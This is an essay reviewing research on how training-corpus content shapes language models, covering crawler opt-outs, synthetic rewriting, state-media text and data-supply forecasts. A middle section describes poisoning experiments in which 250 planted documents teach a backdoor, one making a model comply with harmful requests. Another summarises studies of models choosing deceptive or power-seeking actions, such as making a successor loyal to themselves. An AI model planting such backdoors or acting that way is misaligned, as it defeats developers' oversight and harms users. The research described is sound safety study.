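The team started from FineWeb-Edu and checked sites' robots.txt files as of January 2025. They deleted every page that a site had blocked to all bots or to any of 11 AI crawlers, including copies that Common Crawl had collected years before the block. This removed 8% of the tokens. The shares of news articles and of science and technology fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the mix of subjects otherwise hardly changed.

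One experiment trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from each corpus. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the one without the refused pages was trained on other pages in their place. This method measures the gap between the models exactly, but every comparison needs a full training run.

The other design takes less compute. It starts with a model already trained on 90 billion or 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text, then continues training for another 10 or 100 billion tokens, with or without some of the refused pages mixed in. This resembles what happens when a developer buys a publisher's archive late in training.

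### General knowledge

The models trained from scratch were scored on ten standard tests of school science, common sense and reading. In one test, WinoGrande, the model must choose which of two nouns a pronoun refers to.

| Training corpus | Average of ten tests | WinoGrande | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| With refused pages | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without refused pages | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
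| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.8 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

(The paper prints 42.6 for the last average, but its ten scores give 42.8.)

The model without refused pages led only because of WinoGrande, a test where guessing scores 50%. On the other nine tests it was 0.3 points behind. With one training run per corpus, neither difference is strong evidence. Some of the tests were also too hard to reveal a gap. On a common-sense quiz with five options per question, both models scored between 20% and 21%, about what guessing would give.

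### Where the model lost something

Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by type. The model trained without refused pages did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims people wrote to fool language models. The team suggests, but did not test, that science and medical sites supply much of the structured text and that newspapers help a model resist falsehoods.

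Medicine was the only subject where they found a consistent loss in the cheaper design. They took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and added back text from nine medical sites, including WebMD and the journal publisher BioMed Central. The model's score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on Pinocchio's questions about public health and science rose from 44.5% to 46.9%.

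These gains are modest. PubMedQA's test has 500 questions, so 1.6 points is eight questions, and in the shorter run the same addition lowered the score by two. Adding back ten news sites did not help with questions based on Reuters articles. But the medical text may have made a difference only because there was more of it. The medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion, and the team mixed them in at their natural proportions.

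### Why removing newspapers changed so little

Removing the 1,158 news publishers cut another 4% of the tokens. Scores did not fall even on Pinocchio's questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most. Fan and colleagues think other sites had republished much of the content.

Deleting pages from sites that refused crawlers only reduced the share of documents in the corpus that had a run of 50 words in common with a New York Times article from 0.354% to 0.267%. One that remained was a personal blog's copy of a report on a quantum computing laboratory run by Google and a NASA affiliate. It was not deleted because the blog did not refuse crawlers.

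Sites that refuse AI crawlers may themselves copy text from elsewhere, and a corpus loses very little without a site that mostly republishes. Medical Xpress refuses AI crawlers, but some of its articles are university press releases that anyone can read elsewhere. Some matches with Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were quotations, including a verse of Poe's "The Raven".

The team tested for knowledge specific to the Times with 1,000 four-option questions that a language model wrote from Times articles. The model trained with refused pages answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without them answered 27.5%. Guessing would give 25%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the test is noisy. When the team added all the refused text back for the last tenth of training, the score was 26.9%, lower than that of the model trained without it. A model trained for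 1.7 trillion tokens on permitted text alone scored 30.2%, so longer training on other pages helped more than the Times's own articles did.

### How far the result carries

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so an article published after a newspaper blocked its crawler is missing from both corpora unless someone copied it elsewhere. The experiment measures the effect of deleting old pages from sites that later blocked crawlers. It cannot measure what a model loses when crawlers never collect the new pages, which is now the usual situation for events those sites report.

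The models were also too small and too briefly trained to learn many rare facts. A run of 100 billion tokens covers less than a tenth of FineWeb-Edu, so neither model is likely to have trained on a given page that appears only once. Fan and colleagues point out that larger models memorise more readily, but they leave open whether the gap grows with size.

The choice of corpus may also have hidden part of the loss. FineWeb-Edu selects for school-level material, and most of the tests cover school-level knowledge, which thousands of open sites repeat. Other sites also copy famous newspapers the most. But if only the Millford Gazette reported why Mill Bridge closed, there may be no blog with a copy to keep the story in the corpus.

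None of the tests measures depth or sourcing. A multiple-choice question can show whether a model knows that a bridge closed, but not whether it would name the engineer who ordered the closure or tell an inspection report from a rumour. The opt-outs also date from January 2025, before large publishers began refusing every bot not on an approved list.

### Apertus, a larger model trained without refused pages

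The same two universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre applied this filter to a much larger model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The researchers took the January 2025 opt-outs of the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text and applied them to crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. They kept sites whose robots.txt file they could not reach.

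Apertus shows that a model trained this way can compete with some well-known ones. The table compares it, before post-training, with Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not released. The factual average covers seven tests, including one about Switzerland.

| Model | General language | Factual average | Questions about Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 58.5 |
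| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 68.6 |

The smaller Apertus model beats its rival on facts, but the larger one trails by eight points. The refused pages could explain this gap, since a bigger model has more room for the rare facts they contain, but so could several other differences. About 40% of Apertus's training data is not in English, and its training method limits verbatim memorisation. The team also suspects that the 70B model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was too low. Isolating the effect of the refused pages would require comparing Apertus with an otherwise identical model trained with them, but the published comparisons are with other developers' models.

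A second version of Apertus came out in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports better scores on nearly every test. Xu and colleagues still apply opt-outs retroactively, though the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, adds "where possible". They acknowledge that models with fully public data still trail those whose developers release only the finished model. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks that make the model less competitive.

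### What happens when developers rewrite pages

Developers also rewrite the pages they are free to use. A language model can rephrase a cluttered or badly written page into cleaner text, and a new model trains on the result. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to see when this helps.

The researchers had Mistral-7B, a small open model, rewrite Common Crawl pages either as clear prose in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. The model also wrote new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the pages. They then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on original text, on each kind of synthetic text, and on mixtures. They judged each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text.

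| Training text | Result compared with original pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster, and worse for larger models |
| One third rephrased, two thirds original | Same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the training, when data are plentiful |
| Textbook chapters only | Notably higher loss |
| One third textbook, two thirds original | Better after about 20 billion tokens, but the advantage seems to shrink in larger models |

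The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Rewriting models larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training data.

The original pages probably help because they contain words that are missing from the rewrites. Kang and colleagues found that loss rose when words common in the test text were rare or absent in the training data, and Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because Common Crawl was also the closest match to the test text and still did not produce the best model.

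The study's baseline was unfiltered Common Crawl, which makes rewriting look better than it would against filtered data. Some of the gain may come from removing junk, which an ordinary filter could do with less computation. The forecasts for large amounts of data extrapolate to 8 trillion tokens from runs of up to 100 billion. The study covers only one round of training on synthetic text, so it cannot rule out a decline over several generations of models.

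Two studies from 2026 compare training on rewritten text with training on filtered text. *DataOrchestra* trained models with half a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Two earlier rewriting methods did poorly when models were trained only on rewritten pages. Replacing half of the rewrites with the best original pages made both methods outperform plain web text, while using random originals gave less reliable results. The paper's own system, which decides passage by passage what to rewrite and leaves good passages unchanged, did best.

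*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) tested rewritten medical web pages as training data for encoders, which are models that represent text for tasks such as search but do not write it. With 100,000 source pages, rewrites by Google's Gemma gave better results than the originals. With a million pages, Gemma's rewrites made results worse, and only those by Alibaba's Qwen still helped. The best corpus combined Qwen's rewrites with filtered originals. Rewriting seems to help most when good text is scarce.

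Rewriting can also shorten pages considerably. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), articles rewritten in the style of Wikipedia averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the original corpus. A limit of 1,024 tokens on each rewrite accounts for some of the difference. The rest could be the removal of clutter or the loss of detail. Average loss is a poor way to tell which, because a missing surname barely affects it.

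### Whether publishers' copies would act the same way

A plain Markdown copy that keeps every sentence of an article should affect a model much as the original article does when its text is extracted well, so the results on rephrasing have little bearing on it. They are more relevant to summaries and to pages that an owner has reworded for AI systems.

Such pages could bring some of the same benefits. The rules AutoGEO learned for getting a page cited include explaining causes and giving clear steps, and developers ask for similar clarity when they rephrase text. A hotel page rewritten this way might well be easier to learn from than the original.

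But a hotel wants its pages to make it sound good, while a developer gains nothing if the rewriting model makes one hotel sound better than another. The rewriting model will make mistakes, but many of them will differ from page to page and partly cancel out across thousands of pages. The hotels' changes won't cancel out, because they all make the hotels sound better. If every hotel in a town removes complaints about noise from its pages, a model that trains on them will learn that the town is quiet. A low loss would not reveal the problem, because uniformly cheerful text is easy to predict.

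The developer also has the original page, and the experiments suggest keeping it in the training data. But when a publisher sends crawlers only the machine copy, the crawlers never collect the ordinary page. The closest comparison is then with models trained only on rewritten text. In Kang and colleagues' study, these models did no better than models trained on the original pages. In the medical study, rewrites alone helped, but less as the number of pages grew.

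These arguments are only extrapolations, because the experiments used developers' rewrites. To test them directly, researchers would train models on three versions of the same pages: the original, a faithful machine copy and a copy written to attract agents. They would need to question the models about particular facts and recommendations as well as measure loss.

### What could replace closed text

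In Fan and colleagues' second design, adding medical text late in training gave some benefit, so a developer that can afford to license an archive need not start training again to use it. Adding news late did not help with the questions about the Times, on which the model scored 30.1% with the added text and 30.2% without it. EPFL's Meditron FO, a framework for building open medical models on Apertus and other models, would be a good place to test the medical result at a larger scale. Netzwoche describes the framework in *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026).

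Archives are weakest on local and very recent knowledge. Developers have signed licences mainly with large publishers, so a regional paper's coverage of its council may have no buyer. An archive also ends on the day it is delivered, so adding later events requires another delivery and more training.

Retrieval handles recent facts better. When Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model, the Times article behind each question, its wrong answers fell from 83 to 10 per 1,000. R1 had written the questions itself, and its high score without the articles may mean that many answers could be guessed from the options. Still, when a model can fetch the page that contains a fact, reading the page is a good substitute for having memorised the fact.

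Retrieval does not supply the background a model needs to use the page. The model has to detect that its first answer may be out of date before it searches, and then identify which of the pages it finds is right. Among other things, the model trained without refused pages lost resistance to false claims. Retrieval would therefore depend most on an ability that missing text may weaken. It also fails if the site refuses retrieval crawlers as well as training crawlers.

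Synthetic data can restate what is already known more clearly and in more forms. Rephrasing may help a model learn a fact that appears on only a few open pages, but it cannot recover the engineers' doubts from a reprint that left them out. A textbook chapter that a model writes from its own knowledge cannot supply facts the model never learned. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Phi-4, a Microsoft model that used a good deal of such text, acknowledged weak factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

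The remaining option is to train on tasks whose answers a program can check. The first Apertus did not use this method, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues give that as a reason for its weak mathematics and coding. The 70B version scored 30.8% on a set of competition problems, against 60.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Apertus 1.5 added such training, and its optional reasoning mode raises the 8B model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The reasoning mode and the new training are separate changes, so the 20 points do not measure the effect of the training alone.

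A model can improve at mathematics and programming this way without training on more newspaper articles. The method is much less useful for history, medical judgement or current events, where a program can mark an answer only if someone has already established the facts. To train a model on whether Mill Bridge is safe, a developer would need the engineers' findings as the answer key, and those are in the article that the Gazette has closed.

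## Training experiments on planted and slanted text

Deleting the pages of sites that refuse crawlers hardly changed what Fan and colleagues' models learned, because many other pages contained the same information. When few other pages cover a topic, a small amount of added text can change a model a great deal. The most extreme evidence comes from poisoning experiments, in which researchers plant text in a corpus to make a model trained on it behave in a chosen way.

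### How many planted documents it takes

Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the corpus. One used 0.1%, which would be 15 billion tokens in a corpus the size of FineWeb. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the corpus.

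The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using larger corpora for larger models, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

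The pattern held for two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, planted in post-training data, made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In that test, the backdoor needed about as many planted examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

250 web pages may not be enough to give a model a new opinion, even if they are enough to teach it a response to a trigger phrase. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document counteracts the planted ones, but other pages may contradict a planted belief. If someone planted 250 pages claiming that saboteurs damaged Mill Bridge, and the corpus had 50 other pages about the bridge, the planted pages would make up five sixths of the pages on the subject. If the planted pages claimed that vaccines are dangerous, millions of pages would contradict them. Values are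 even harder to plant because they have to affect the model's behaviour in many situations that the planted pages never mention. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

They also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas web text must first be crawled and then survive filtering and duplicate removal. They did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and earlier studies of whether backdoors persist have had conflicting results.

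### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant text for language models is the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 websites that do no original reporting and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents the training of a multilingual model, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and The Decoder reports that one site gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, and the tactic became known as "LLM grooming".

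A month later the misinformation tracker NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested the chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. They reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers, identified the story as disinformation in about 48%, and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

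*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) criticises the audit because NewsGuard did not release all its prompts and wrote some of them to get around safety filters. Its team put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning. All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered, and none came from the three prompts about false claims that well-known outlets had debunked. The team concluded that the cause was data voids, subjects on which good sources have published little or nothing.

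That explanation fits the citations well, but it doesn't rule out grooming. Flooding the web should work best on subjects that nobody else covers, so a successful campaign would produce much the same citations. With only 13 prompts, the 5% figure also depends heavily on which questions the team chose.

The results depend heavily on the questions asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested claims in about 70% of answers, many of which included a caveat. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers and Mistral in about a third. The rates of 5%, 33% and 70% do not show a trend, because they come from different questions, models and definitions.

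The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), suggests that neither grooming nor data voids explain most citations of hostile-state sources. It covered 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI search assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of those citations. Most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and these were most common on well-documented subjects. The answers were generally accurate but rarely identified state-owned sources as such. In a separate test in five western European languages, ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that almost a fifth of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources.

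### Retrieval or training

These audits mostly measure retrieval. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually downloaded it while answering. Some stories in NewsGuard's audit were only weeks old, too recent for the chatbots to have learned in pretraining. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the gap between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, with and without retrieved articles from state media. The articles made answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and more in two. Answers in different languages disagreed most when each model was given only one claimant's English-language articles. The experiment involved no training, so reading the articles was enough to change the answers. The models date from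 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

An auditor can isolate what a model has learned by switching off web search and asking again. Blocking particular sites is less informative. In a small test for GDI, blocking 191 sites removed nearly all of them from Claude's search results, but 10 of 34 answers still agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other. The claim could have come from a copy on another site or from training, or the difference between the conditions could be due to chance.

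### State media in training corpora

State media articles can enter a corpus without anyone planning it, because they are numerous and usually free to read. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for pages from outlets that governments own or fund. They divided the outlets into editorially independent ones, such as the BBC, and state-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT.

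In the English data, state-controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent state media shrank. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages. Multiplying these figures shows that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the corpus, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since late 2024 to publishers that opted out of crawling. They applied 2025 labels to every year, but with 2022 labels the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

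In languages with little text online, state media take up much more of the corpus. The last column of this table is the product of the other two.

| Language | State media's share of pages | Part of that from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
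| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| English, 2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% |

The controlled outlets don't all take the same side. The 2025 labels put America's Radio Free Asia in the same category as China's Xinhua.

Counting state media websites also misses copies of their text on other sites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus derived mainly from Common Crawl, with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came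 from a known government or news site. Those documents make up about 0.2% of the Chinese text, the same share that Li and colleagues found for Chinese by counting state media sites in a different corpus. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that counting websites could miss most of the state's wording.

Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had trained on little Chinese, and continued pretraining separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web text. They gave each copy ordinary English post-training and asked it about China's leaders and political system. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost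 80% of the time. The other two sets also shifted the answers, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on random web text both answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered no and described China as a democracy.

The 80% figure measures only the direction of change, so a slightly warmer answer counts the same as one that reverses the model's view. The experiment also gave the articles unusual weight, because they were the only text used at the end of pretraining and the model had been trained on little other Chinese. The same 6,400 articles scattered through a commercial corpus would probably have much less effect.

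The evidence for commercial models is indirect. When given the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated articles, the models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of them, so they had very probably trained on the text. GPT-3.5 answered questions about China in both Chinese and English, and human raters who did not know the original language picked the Chinese answer as more favourable 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models answering in that language were more favourable to the government where the press is less free.

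Messing, one of the paper's authors, reran the audits on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The newer models completed the state media phrases much more often than the older ones had.

This correlation has other possible explanations. People in some of these countries may really think well of their governments, or may write as if they do because criticism is dangerous. Such self-censorship is also an effect of state control, but it works by keeping criticism out of the corpus and doesn't require propaganda. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone. I think the Llama experiment is the best evidence that the mechanism exists, and the audits are the best evidence that something consistent with it has reached commercial products.

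Some developers have started to filter out slanted text. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing Russian-language text on subjects where the developers judged state propaganda to be pervasive. Such a filter may also remove independent Russian writing on the same subjects.

### Text about AI itself

A corpus also contains a lot of text about how AI systems behave, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. A model that is trained to predict text and then told that it is an AI may behave as such text describes. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means acting against the intentions of developers or users, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

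For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text. To remove most text about AI from the second model's pretraining data, the team discarded about 9% of the data and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two models trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

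The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. Some of the scenarios came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
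|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest result. The team wrote an average of about 2,800 aligned documents for each article question, so the fall to 9% could have come from something close to memorising the answers. The fall to 6% on the textbook questions makes that explanation unlikely, although both sets of questions share a format and a general theme.

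The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The team presented the options in both orders, so a model that guesses or always picks the first option scores 50% on these questions. The ordinary model's 45% is close to guessing and doesn't show that it tends to misbehave nearly half the time. Adding bad examples raised the rate to 51% on one group of questions and had no effect on the other. Removing text about AI lowered the rate, but a model trained without that text may just pick whichever option sounds nicer.

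Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, using millions of example conversations and then 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on aligned documents did so 9% of the time. The gap between them fell from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained. The model trained on bad examples now chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. The team suggests that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly.

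The timing of the text also matters. Adding half a billion tokens of aligned documents in the last 1% of pretraining brought the misaligned rate after post-training to 15.2%. Spreading about ten times as much throughout pretraining brought it to 13.2%. Bad examples also had a more lasting effect when added late than those spread throughout.

The added documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by between two and four points. They did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

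The 25-point gap may not carry over to a commercial model. Each condition had a single training run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent with real tools. The biggest difference is in the post-training, which left out several methods that leading developers now use. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at the behaviours in the test might close much of the gap.

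### The politics of a corpus

The idea that training text shapes a model's politics predates the current concern about agents. According to Li and colleagues, Shangbin Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models pick up political biases from pretraining text and carry them into other tasks, such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. In 2024 Kai Chen and colleagues found that even a small amount of slanted post-training data could shift a model's positions, including on topics the data did not cover. The Llama experiment on Chinese news is the newest evidence and the most direct, because it compares scripted articles with other coverage of the same events.

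These experiments show that slanted text can shift a model's answers, but they use it in high concentrations. The change in public corpora is much milder, even though balanced outlets refuse crawlers more often. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's analysis of political content in FineWeb, hyperpartisan sources gained only about three percentage points in five years. If a model's answers matched the proportions in its corpus, about three more in every hundred would be hyperpartisan. Both left-wing and right-wing sources grew, so part of this effect would cancel out on questions that divide left from right.

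For general questions about American politics, the drift is probably too small to notice next to the effects of post-training or the user's wording. I am less sure about particular subjects. If only two partisan sites covered a local dispute, for example, the training data would have no large body of balanced text to dilute their slant.

The case for concern is stronger when people ask a model about their government in a small language. Controlled outlets supplied between 6% and 10% of the available web text in Uyghur and Khmer, and probably far more of the text on politics. Even in Chinese, which has much more text, Waight and colleagues found that these political subjects had the highest share of matching documents.

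### Whether post-training decides

One reply is that developers do not leave a model's values to the web. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, published in January 2026, that explains how they should behave and why. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026. Post-training is also more concentrated and repetitive than pages scattered through trillions of tokens, and it targets the behaviour in question. Chen and colleagues' finding that a little post-training data moved a model's politics supports this reply, as does the recovery of the model that Tice and colleagues had trained on bad examples.

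DeepSeek V4 Pro may be another example. Most models favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English, but Messing found that this one strongly favours it in both. If Chinese web text were the only cause, one would expect a weaker effect in English. The developer's own choices could explain the difference, though *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* cautions that training data, supported languages and moderation rules all vary with a developer's home region, and outsiders can't easily separate their effects.

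Other results show the limits of post-training. Commercial models get far more of it than any model in these experiments, yet every current model that Messing tested still answers questions about China's leaders more favourably in Chinese. I doubt any developer intended this. More likely, developers do most of their post-training and testing in English and on subjects they expect to cause trouble, so what a model learned from its corpus persists in other languages and on other subjects.

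Post-training is also less effective when the corpus lacks the relevant facts. Training a model on a constitution can make it honest and even-handed about Mill Bridge, but if it has not learned that the engineers had doubts, it will still repeat the council's press release. The reply is therefore strongest for general conduct, such as whether a model deceives its users, and weakest for judgements that depend on particular facts.

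### Writing for future models

People with good intentions may also want to write text to shape models. The Hyperstition project collected hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, and Tice and colleagues used them in some of their training experiments. The method resembles what the Pravda network seems to be attempting, but these researchers knew what the stories were and could measure their effect, while the Pravda network depends on developers collecting its articles without noticing.

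Writers who only publish on the web have little influence on a model's general character. An essayist who has written 500 essays of 2,000 tokens each has produced a million tokens. The smallest addition that Tice and colleagues tested was half a billion tokens, the work of 500 such essayists, and it made up half of the last stretch of pretraining. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, the same half a billion tokens would be 0.003% of the text. Smaller additions might also work, but a developer who selects a collection for late training can give it far more weight than its writers can by publishing more.

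The essayist, like a company promoting an obscure product, has a better chance of influencing what a model learns about a subject that few others discuss. If the person who proposed an idea wrote most of the pages about it, a model will probably learn the idea in that person's terms.

The experiments give people little reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI for fear of teaching models to be dangerous. Adding examples of AI behaving well reduced misaligned choices far more than removing text about AI did, and a model trained on both the ordinary warnings and the good examples did about as well as one trained on the good examples without the warnings. Many of the good examples also described the danger openly, with an AI that considers deceiving its developers and decides against it.

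## Forecasts and how they have fared

Experiments can show how a given corpus affects a model, but not what future corpora will contain. Researchers have made forecasts about future corpora since 2022, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Many forecasts described what would happen if developers or site owners behaved in a certain way. If they behaved differently, the outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was right or wrong.

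### When public human text runs out

The best-known forecasts come from the research institute Epoch AI. Its 2022 paper *Will we run out of ML data?*, by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

Training sets outgrew the team's estimate of the stock of high-quality text on schedule, since the estimate was about 10 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. But the forecast failed, because the stock was far larger than estimated and developers did not run short. The team had assumed that high-quality text was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Work on the RefinedWeb corpus then showed that models trained on carefully filtered web text, which is much more plentiful, could do better than models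 trained on curated text. The team had warned that its assumptions about data efficiency were unrealistic, but the main error was in the size of the stock.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, moved the date to 2028, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2026 and 2032. They started from the size of Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their median is 510 trillion because they combined ranges of values instead of multiplying single numbers.

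"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on, and that repeating it in training multiplies its value by three to five. If 20% of the web's 510 trillion tokens are usable and repetition triples their value, the effective stock is 510 × 0.2 × 3, or about 300 trillion tokens. That matches the paper's published estimate, which has a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

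The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while the stock was growing by at most 10% a year. If the stock stays fixed, the number of years *t* until a dataset matches it follows from

10 × 2.4ᵗ = 300, so *t* = log 30 / log 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years.

On that basis, the stock of text would run out in 2028. It would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. In the most extreme case the team considered, it would have run out in 2025, but nothing published suggests that it did.

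The main forecast is not yet due. Its trend implies 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026, and the published figures for two large open models are lower. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for its larger model, including code and mathematics. Two models are too few to judge the trend, especially as some leading companies do not publish the size of their datasets. The forecast could also still be right despite the shortfall. From 33 trillion in mid-2026, growth of 2.4-fold a year would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028, and growth of 1.5-fold a year would reach it in late 2031, which is still within the forecast range.

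Refusals have little effect on when datasets reach the limit. If they removed 30% of the usable stock, a dataset growing 2.4-fold a year would reach the limit only about five months earlier. They have more effect on which text is left.

Developers are already preparing for a shortage of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. From experiments limited to 200 million tokens, it estimates that the standard method would need about five times as much data to match the best combination of techniques. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, but that the gains from further repetition fall quickly.

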